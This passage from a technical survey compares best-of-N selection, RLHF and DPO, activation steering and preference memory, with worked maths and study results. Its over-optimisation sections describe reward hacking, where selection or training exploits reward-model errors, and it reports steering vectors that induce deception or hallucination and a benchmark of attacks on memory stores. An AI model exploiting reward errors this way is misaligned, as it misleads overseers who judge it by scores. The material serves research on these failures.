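Few studies directly compare reward-guided generation with a well-trained RLHF or DPO model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, notes that researchers often include best-of-N as a baseline for RLHF, but that it is better seen as a way to use more computation at inference. The paper still accepts the comparison in some contexts.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports the clearest win for guidance. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4 preferred the guided answers to those of a DPO-tuned model 73% to 77% of the time, depending on the setting. The DPO model always wrote its most likely token. However, the guidance uses both the DPO-tuned model and the version that preceded DPO, so the result shows that guidance can add to training, not that it can replace it. The DPO model was probably a weak baseline as well, since the experimenters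 used only a tenth of the training data and updated only small add-on matrices.

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMdoctor* that guiding an untuned large model with a smaller one surpasses DPO. They tested this on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, and their DPO baseline had one pass over the data. They also argue that ordinary token-level guidance limits how well the large model can perform, because strong enough guidance makes it imitate the small scorer and lose the advantage of its size. LLMdoctor therefore takes its training signal from the large model itself. It compares each token's probability under a prompt asking for helpful answers with its probability under a prompt asking for unhelpful ones, and rewards or penalises only the tokens where the two differ clearly.

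Guidance can also fail to improve outputs. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applied controlled decoding to Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts and found no meaningful improvement with any reward model, strength, dataset size or scorer architecture it tried. The paper attributes this to a limitation of the decoding procedure. Another possible reason is that Meta had already trained this model on preferences, leaving little for a scorer to add.

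He and colleagues report that training took 18.7 H100 processor-hours with DPO, 30.6 with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and 58.1 with PPO, the older standard algorithm. These figures include the reward model where there is one. The final win rates against the reference model were 84.4% for DPO, 81.6% for GRPO and 79.8% for PPO, so the methods that used more processor time did not do better here. The experiment has no best-of-N baseline, so the estimate of six samples above is still a calculation that has not been tested here.

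All of these win rates depend on an automatic judge. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-N with reinforcement learning for image generators, warns that the choice of judge can reverse a comparison, and that a metric can be accurate on single images but wrong about the image a search selects. The study therefore included manual checks of both selected and random images.

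### Over-optimisation

A search for high scores also finds the reward model's mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are worthless but score higher than everything else. At least one of them appears in 15% of draws at N = 16, in 47% at N = 64 and in 92% at N = 256, and whenever one appears, best-of-N returns it. Suppose also that the scorer ranks the other 99% perfectly, and that their true quality runs evenly from 0 to 1. The average quality of the returned answer is then

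$$0.99^{N}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

| N | Chance of a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Quality peaks at nine or ten samples. With 64 samples it is barely better than with one, even though the average reward score rises throughout. This reward model would look excellent in an ordinary test, because it ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly.

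The ideal RLHF model fails the same way on the same example. If the scores are converted to percentiles between 0 and 1, it gives a worthless answer 15% of the time with a tilt of $\lambda=16$, 47% with $\lambda=64$ and 92% with $\lambda=256$. With raw scores, these rates would also depend on how far the worthless answers outscore the rest.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general condition under which RLHF and best-of-N make an unwanted behaviour more common. RLHF weights each answer by an exponential of its reward, and best-of-N weights it by $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the answer's reward percentile among the reference model's outputs. With either method, the behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it carry more weight on average than those that do not. As N grows, almost all the weight moves to the top percentiles, so a flaw that is rare overall can become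 common in the output if it is common among the highest-scoring answers.

### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues call the strength at which true quality peaks the hacking threshold. Their main theorem is that as N, or the corresponding setting of best-of-Poisson or the tilted distribution, increases, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. Quality can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

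The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with a thousand, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold for best-of-N in the usual case of over-optimisation, where true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it.

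Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point as follows:

1. Collect a sample of answers with both the reward model's score and a true score, which might come from people or from a much more expensive judge.
2. Convert the reward model's scores to percentiles $u$.
3. Solve for the setting at which a small increase no longer changes average true quality. For best-of-N the condition is

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0,$$

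where $r_t(u)$ is the true quality at percentile $u$. In the example with 1% worthless answers, the solution is N ≈ 9.5.

Someone has to supply the true scores, but only once, for calibration. If the curve might have more than one turning point, plotting it is also useful, because a solver could stop at the wrong one.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the scores so that, within the top 5%, higher scores meant lower true quality. Soft best-of-N with a tuned $\lambda$ then beat plain best-of-N by about 10% in true reward once N reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they used very small reward models, some trained on preference labels with 25% noise, and took the true scores from a larger reward model. Tuning recovered the peak in true reward where over-optimisation occurred, but the best setting was no steering when the small model's scores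 conflicted with true quality from the start.

### When best-of-N is the right method

Knowing the best N does not settle whether some other rule would do better with the same samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-N with any target distribution $\pi^*$ that one might hope to match. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers, and measure coverage by

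$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

In the three-answer example from the previous section, a target that always gives answer C has a coefficient of 10, because the reference model writes C one time in ten. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the target's true reward by at most

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

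provided that N is large enough relative to $C$. More samples shrink the first term, because they make a good candidate more likely. They enlarge the second, because they give the reward model more chances to be wrong. The best N grows roughly as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so halving the reward model's error raises it by a factor of about 1.6.

Even with the best N, the shortfall can be on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. If the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N reaches the optimum when the target never gives an answer more than a modest multiple of its reference probability. Tasks with right and wrong answers often meet this condition. For example, if half of the reference model's answers are correct, a target that gives only correct ones just doubles their probabilities.

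Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism lets users set the amount of sampling separately from the strength of steering. It gives each answer a weight that increases linearly with its score above a threshold, and gives answers below the threshold zero weight. The tilted distribution uses an exponential weight instead. In the three-answer example with a strength setting of 1, InferenceTimePessimism would return A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. For a fixed strength, its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

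Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. With 8,192 samples and OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion weights, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-weight reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. A better reward model therefore mattered much more than a better selection rule. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its strength but left best-of-N at 8,192 samples. Many of the differences across their benchmarks are within statistical error.

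Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue against measuring success by a numerical true reward. People choose between answers, so nobody observes such a reward, and it may not even exist. They instead measure success by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it ranks a pair of answers wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than their own regularised variant. Block worked on both papers, and their results do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. Win rate suits choices about tone but is less suited to safety, because a clumsy answer and a dangerous one both count as a single loss. Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N deteriorates when N is too large, and they prove that their variant does not.

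A different kind of pessimism penalises individual answers that look unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. The prediction error is low for answers like those in training and high for odd ones, so they subtract a multiple of it from the score:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

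where $\alpha$ is the squared prediction error. They then run best-of-N on the adjusted scores. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with OASST as the reward model, first at its peak and then with 512 samples. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K answers.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
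| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution removes most of the decline on GSM8K and much of it on BIG-Bench Hard. However, the last column shows that caution alone, which ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical-looking answer, beats the combination on two of the three benchmarks and nearly equals it on GSM8K. Typical answers to a mathematics problem are often right. For a preference such as "answer briefly", the most typical answer is the one the model would have given anyway, so caution could stop a bad scorer from doing damage but would not steer by itself. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well the combination would work for human preferences.

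### Over-optimisation in training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for this kind of experiment in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the imitations. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their results showed that the gold score could eventually fall with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N.

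*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a similar test of best-of-N with Gemma 2B models, using up to 405 samples (about 5 nats). It compared three reward models. The standard Bradley-Terry model's selections got the highest scores from the model that chose them but the lowest from the gold model. A rising score therefore doesn't show that steering is working, whichever method produced it.

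He and colleagues show that DPO can fail in a way that best-of-N cannot. As their DPO model moved further from the reference model, it kept getting better at telling which of two answers people had preferred in held-out data, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. They attribute this to DPO learning from a fixed set of answers. As the model changes, those answers resemble its own less and less, so it can get better at comparing them while its new answers get worse. Best-of-N can still misjudge answers, but it avoids this problem because it scores the same answers it chooses from.

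In their GRPO run, a reward model scored the current model's own answers, and the reward and the win rate rose together throughout training. DPO still had the higher win rate for the same KL divergence at small distances from the reference model, and it finished ahead in the cost comparison, so this result doesn't make GRPO the better method. GRPO may also be prone to over-optimisation, since the run may have stopped before the win rate began to fall.

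Another of their measurements suggests that the gains from training can eventually reverse. For each held-out pair, they checked whether training had raised the probability of the answer that people preferred by more than that of the other answer. Among methods that train on a reward model's judgements, the most heavily trained models, those with high KL divergence, agreed with people less than 50% of the time. Best-of-N is partly protected because moving far from the original model takes so much computation, while training can keep moving the model away from the answers that the reward model learned to judge.

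### Turning the strength down

An operator who finds that best-of-64 selects too strongly can switch to best-of-10 at the next request. In the example with 1% worthless answers, this would raise average quality from 0.52 to 0.82. The operator can also vary the strength by request, such as little selection for medical questions and more for poems. But the right strength is hard to know. Huang and colleagues point out that the safe number of samples varies from prompt to prompt and may be impossible to know in advance, so a single calibrated value is a compromise.

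After RLHF, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint or train again with a higher price on KL divergence. Checkpoints offer only the strengths that training happened to pass through, and retraining even a 7-billion-weight model cost He and colleagues between 19 and 58 processor-hours. A developer who still has the reference model can also run both models and blend their probabilities. For an ideally trained model,

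$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-a}\,\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x)^{a}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{a\lambda r(x,y)},$$

so $a=\tfrac12$ halves the tilt. This is exact for whole answers and approximate for single tokens, and it means running two models for every request.

Lowering N weakens selection but cannot remove the effects of any earlier RLHF, because at N = 1 the user still gets the reference model's own answer.

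## How does steering internal activations compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

A reward model scores text that the language model has written or is about to write. Activation steering acts earlier, by changing the numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. In most published tests, a good prompt works at least as well as steering and damages the rest of the answer less, but the operator can set a steering vector's strength to any value.

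### From examples to a vector

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. The final version determines the probabilities for the next token. If software adds a vector at one layer, all later layers work from the altered list.

The recipe given earlier for a brevity vector, subtracting one average from another, is the standard one. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five prompts that call for a behaviour and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and paired each with 20 questions. They ran the 200 combinations through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activity at layer 15. In symbols, the vector is

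$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\mathbf{h}_i^{+}-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\mathbf{h}_j^{-}.$$

The size of $\mathbf{v}$, which software multiplies by the strength $\alpha$ before adding it, depends on the layer and the examples, so an $\alpha$ of 2 can be mild for one vector and destructive for another. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, therefore use

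$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\bar n\,\hat{\mathbf{v}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the vector scaled to length one and $\bar n$ adjusts for the layer.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) over terse answers and (1, 2) over long ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). With $\alpha=0.5$, steering changes a token's activations from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). If the first number were also the score of the token that ends the answer, that token's probability relative to the others would rise by a factor of $e\approx2.7$, or $e^2\approx7.4$ with $\alpha=1$. In a real model, the layers between the steered layer and the output are non-linear, so the effect can't be calculated directly from the vector.

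Subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the terse examples are also less friendly, some unfriendliness ends up in the vector.

### The response to strength

Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 on 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas, writing styles and imitations of famous people, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Expression of the trait rose, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and came close to zero at the highest strengths. Past the peak, the text had probably broken down too far for the trait to show. A few formatting traits kept improving with more strength.

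The comparison with prompting the same model depended on the kind of behaviour. The table gives average trait scores out of 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. That fits the table. Results were mixed for style instructions, the group nearest to "answer briefly". Steering handled double spacing well but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Steered answers were also much less relevant, averaging 44 out of 100 across all trials, while the two prompted models in the study averaged 79 and 82.

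Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the steered trait score (−0.05). An operator therefore has to test a vector to find out how well it works.

### Learned interventions

Other methods train the vector, or a small function that computes one, without changing the model's weights. The simplest of these methods choose the vector that makes a set of example answers most probable.

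Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the question of why prompts usually work better than vectors. They took answers that a model had written under a steering prompt, computed the activity for the same text with and without that prompt, and subtracted. The prompt changed the activity strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Their replacement sets the strength token by token:

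$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\max(0,\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

Training finds the direction $\mathbf{z}$ and the parameters $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, which set how strongly to steer each token. The version that does this at every layer is called A-PSR. It is trained on answers in which a prompt had already produced the trait, so it requires a prompt that works at least some of the time.

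Developers can also train a vector on preference pairs. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method called BiPO, which borrows the idea of DPO. In its basic form, a DPO-style objective for a vector minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{v}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{v}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

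where $\pi_{\mathbf{v}}$ is the model with the vector added, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model without it, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers. DPO would adjust billions of weights to lower this loss. Here only the few thousand numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ change.

### SteerScope

The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It compares 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Nineteen methods steer activations. The other four are two kinds of prompt, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small add-on matrices.

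The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Each of the 500 concepts had 72 pairs of example answers, one that expressed it and one that did not. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each new answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures tracked side effects: relevance to the instruction, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The composite side effect is the average loss on these eleven, with each loss taken as a fraction of that measure's scale. The remaining three of the 15 metrics concern transfer to other languages, the amount of training data and the choice of training examples.

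On both models, every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR was one such method. At its selected strength, it raised expression by 1.20 points on the small model and 1.30 on the large one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, or an average loss of 11 to 12 percentage points per measure. On 50 English text concepts, A-PSR raised expression on the 9-billion-weight model by 1.41 points and lowered relevance by 0.20, while prompting raised expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04.

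Weighting eleven such different measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues redrew the weights a million times. In 99.8% of draws for the small model and 99.9% for the large one, no competitor beat prompting on both expression and side effects. When they favoured draws that put nearly all the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. An operator who cares about only one or two kinds of damage could therefore find a vector that beats the prompt.

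Several features of the test probably help prompting. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a tailored instruction for each concept, and every concept could be named in words. The single-layer methods all used layer 20, which may not suit each of them. Forcing an unrelated concept into an answer also makes the answer less relevant almost by design, which would not be true of steering toward brevity. The judge seems good enough for the purpose because, in an earlier study, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about the same as between one person and another.

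For the language test, Yang and colleagues kept each method's strength fixed and tested it on instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The overall score here is the harmonic mean of expression, relevance and fluency, so an answer that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. The gains in the table are for the 2-billion-weight model.

| Method | Gain in English | Average gain in the other four | Share retained, 2B | Share retained, 9B |
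|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SFT | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The difference-of-means vector put as much of the concept into answers in the other languages as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the others. Most of this gap disappeared on the larger model. Because full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, the SFT figures cover only 13 concepts for the small model and 15 for the large one, compared with 50 for the other methods. That is too few to rank SFT against LoRA with confidence.

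Fine-tuning loses much of its advantage when there is little data. Trained on 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, LoRA gained only 0.09 on the larger model, less than the 0.21 gained by a difference-of-means vector. A-PSR still gained 0.91, and prompting, which needed no examples, gained 1.06.

### Which other behaviours change

Ong and colleagues measured how steering each behaviour affected others. They listed 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, and built a steering vector for each in three open models with between 4 billion and 12 billion weights. In each model, about 50 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each of these vectors, the researchers generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, had another model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, and fitted a line to each behaviour's score against strength. The slopes form a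 matrix with a row for each behaviour steered and a column for each behaviour measured.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so a typical vector also changed 22 to 33 behaviours it wasn't meant to. Over the full usable range of strengths, the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Vectors in random directions moved scores by less than 0.01.

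A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix, and it matters for a preference such as "answer briefly". It runs from elaboration to terseness. Vectors that increase initiative or depth of explanation tend to increase the others in that group and suppress concision, and the reverse also holds. A brevity vector is therefore likely to make a model take less initiative and explain less, beyond what fewer words would require. (Response length itself explained at most 19% of the measured effects.)

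Steering one trait often changes another, but not the other way round. On the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. This undermines a common safety check based on the angle between two vectors, because that angle is the same in both directions. Raw angles explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement explained 23%. A vector at a wide angle to the one for refusal could still change how often the model refused.

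Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only ordinary, unsteered answers. From these they fit a matrix $W$ that predicts how activity at the steered layer carries over to a layer four or five steps later, and for each behaviour $j$ a probe $\mathbf{r}_j$ that recognises it there. The predicted effect of vector $i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle W\mathbf{v}_i,\;\mathbf{r}_j\rangle.$$

The forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time for the tenth of effects it ranked largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It is wrong too often to replace testing, but it helps to choose which behaviours to test first. All the scores also depend on a model's judgements, and human ratings reproduced the model's ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviours that Ong and colleagues checked.

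Some side effects of inducing a trait occur whichever method is used. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model refused fewer harmful requests when it was made joyful, whether by a vector or a prompt. An angry model was more toxic but leaked less private information.

### Comparisons with preference training

SteerScope does not compare steering vectors with RLHF, because its SFT and LoRA baselines learn to imitate demonstrations rather than learning from comparisons between answers. A few other studies do include DPO, but their results conflict.

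*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) is the best-controlled of these comparisons. It tests DPO and three steering methods on three models, using the same number of examples from the same safety-preference dataset for each method. DPO prevented harmful answers best and improved steadily with more data. Two simple vector methods barely changed the models' behavior. Flow steering, which moves activations along a learned path, came second. It could match DPO when there were few examples but they were carefully filtered, though it made the model refuse more harmless requests and lose some general knowledge. Much of DPO's protection disappeared after later fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

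Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, came closer to DPO's results with CAST, a method that measures which parts of the model push towards or against a preference, then trains small interventions at a few of those places with a DPO-style loss. The interventions have between 256 and 16,384 trained parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts by GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, a judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one 44% of the time before any preference training, 62.1% after DPO and 61.7% with CAST. Adding CAST to the DPO model raised this to 68.6%. On film reviews, CAST matched DPO's sentiment score with a slightly lower KL divergence per token, about 0.017 against 0.018.

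Results can depend heavily on which tokens are steered. In a question-answering test on Llama 3 8B, when CAST was applied at every token, 82% of responses contained the right answer, but none consisted of exactly that answer. When it was applied only to the prompt tokens, 65% of responses were exactly the right answer, compared with 44% for DPO. These comparisons used DPO models that others had released, with different data and computation, so they show that a small intervention can achieve a similar result, but not which method is more efficient.

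DPO did badly in two further studies. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that models trained with DPO expressed the intended emotion in 58% of answers, compared with 75% for a vector at two middle layers and 87% for a prompt with examples. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tried to reduce the weight that three models gave to particular values when judging everyday conflicts. Supervised fine-tuning on survey ratings shifted the judgements by 5 to 19 points on their probability measure. DPO and steering barely shifted them, except in one case where they moved 4 points the wrong way. Both studies built their comparisons from artificial opposites, such as a statement and its reversal, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues also had trouble keeping DPO training stable. Guan and colleagues' result is a better guide to preference training as developers use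 it, though it covers only safety.

DPO is only one form of preference training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (2023) included RLHF with a reward model and reinforcement learning among its baselines, but it predates most of the learned methods described here. The most direct evidence that a vector could reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning comes from image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors, leaving the image model frozen. The vectors' gains exceeded those of two models whose weights had been tuned by reinforcement learning, though people rated the images about equally. Whether this carries over to language models is an open question.

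### What adjustable strength offers

Words such as "slightly" and "intensely" in a prompt give an operator only coarse control. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests, asking for high instead of medium intensity in a prompt with examples raised the share of answers with the intended emotion from 85% to 87%. Increasing a steering vector's strength from 3 to 5 at two middle layers raised that share from 50% to 75%, but fluency fell from 4.8 to 4.3 out of 5. An operator could use any strength in between, and change it for each request, without retraining.

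A vector can also have a stronger effect than a prompt. A strong vector injected at all layers produced the intended emotion in 92% of answers, more than the best prompt did, though fluency dropped to 2.4. Bas and Novak found the largest advantages over prompting among traits that developers train models to avoid. For hallucination (making up facts), the steered model scored over 60 points higher than the prompted one. This is equally useful to researchers who need examples of a failure to study and to people who want to cause one.

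To get brief answers, the obvious first choice is a sentence in the prompt. A steering vector becomes attractive if the operator has access to the model's internal activations and either the product needs adjustable answer length or the model keeps drifting back to long answers. The operator would then have to calibrate the vector's strength, $\alpha$, much as one calibrates N in best-of-N, by scoring brevity, relevance and initiative at several values. The best strength differs between behaviours, so each new vector needs its own calibration.

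## How are preferences stored outside a model and used in later conversations?

For most preferences, a sentence in the prompt works at least as well as a steering vector, but someone has to supply it in every new conversation. A preference memory automates this by recording what a user seems to want and adding the relevant part to later requests. The model's weights stay the same for everyone.

### The memory cycle

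Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on memory systems, describe a cycle that comes down to two formulas. Let $M_t$ be the contents of the store after session $t$, starting from an empty store $M_0$. Then

$$c_t=\mathrm{retrieve}(M_{t-1},\,\text{request}_t),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\,\text{session}_t).$$

When a request arrives, the first operation searches the store and returns $c_t$, usually a few lines of text. Software puts $c_t$ into the context beside the request, and the model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid c_t,\text{request}_t)$. Two users who type the same request can therefore get different answers from the same weights $\theta$. After the session, $U$ updates the store in a way that depends on the system, such as extracting facts from the transcript, linking them to older entries or merging duplicates.

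The benchmark covers five open-source systems that organise the store differently. Mem0 keeps separate extracted facts, A-MEM keeps linked notes, and Graphiti keeps a graph of people and things and their relations. In all five tests, the record that goes to $U$ leaves out $c_t$ so that the software doesn't copy an old memory back into the store every time it uses one.

$U$ may drop or distort a preference, or retrieval may miss one that is in the store. If the store is small, the software can avoid retrieval misses by inserting everything. This is impossible for large collections. A user's emails and photos often exceed the model's million-token context by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of personalisation in its Gemini assistant.

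The usual search turns each entry and the new request into embeddings and returns the $k$ entries whose embeddings are closest in direction to the request's. This finds entries on the same subject as the request, so it suits facts better than preferences. For example, "Prefers short answers" applies to most requests but resembles hardly any of them. One remedy is to insert general preferences every time. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the older version of Claude's memory supplied a whole summary to each new chat outside a project and rewrote that summary every 24 hours.

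### What the store contains

| Contents | Example | Who produces it | What remains to infer at the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Always give me vegetarian recipes" | The user | Whether it applies |
| Inferred fact | Lives near San Francisco | Software, from chats, files or email | Whether it is still true, and what it implies for the answer |
| Summary of past chats | A paragraph on the user's work and tastes | Software, which keeps rewriting it | Which parts matter now |
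| Past conversation | A full transcript | The user and the assistant | Which passages matter, and what preference they show |
| Edits or comparisons | A draft and the user's corrected version | The user, in the course of working | The preference itself |

The instruction is an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. It is an explicit preference in the classification by Xu and colleagues. Explicit preferences need little interpretation, but users seldom state them, so most systems also rely on inferred preferences.

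Xu and colleagues also separate behavioural preferences, such as tone and style of reasoning, from topical ones, such as an interest in wine. They describe behavioural preferences as often stable across tasks. Formality fits this description less well, since the same person may write casually to a sister and formally to a tax office.

Of the stored preferences, a user's edits and comparisons of answers are the most similar to the data used in RLHF. Like a labeller's rankings, they record reactions to particular answers, but they come from one user and affect only the answers that user receives.

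### Learning a preference from edits

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts before sending them, and their corrections are evidence of what they like. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a way to use this evidence without training the assistant. Fine-tuning a copy for each of millions of users would be expensive, and the copies might lose the safety properties the developer tested in the original.

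Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a short description such as "bullet points, brief" can explain a user's edits. Their algorithm, CIPHER, finds and reuses such descriptions:

1. Compute an embedding of the new document and find the $k$ most similar past ones.
2. Take the descriptions stored with them and, if there are several, have the language model merge them into one.
3. Add the result to the prompt and generate a draft.
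4. Count the tokens that the user inserts, deletes or replaces.
5. If the count exceeds a small tolerance, have the language model describe the preference that best explains the edit. Otherwise keep the description from step 2.
6. Store the description with the document's embedding.

The tolerance in step 5 matters because a model asked to explain why the user made no edits would conclude that the user had no preference, when the draft already matched what the user wanted.

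Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails in separate tests. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and simulated the user. The user wanted something different for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful children's story for news articles. CIPHER had to infer from the text alone which preference applied. The table shows the total number of tokens edited, using the best version of each method that had several.

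| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, inferred from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown to the model as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. That is a little over a third of the reduction achieved by supplying the true preference for summaries, and more than three quarters for emails. On summaries, using a single preference for everything led to more editing than no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single preference pushes every draft strongly towards one style, which the user must undo wherever it is wrong.

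Using descriptions also took fewer tokens than using raw edits. On summaries, CIPHER processed about 300,000 tokens in total, compared with 800,000 for the method that showed past edits as examples. Users can also read and correct the descriptions, though these may not be very accurate. In the version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits to emails, the description best matched the preference for the correct document type only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

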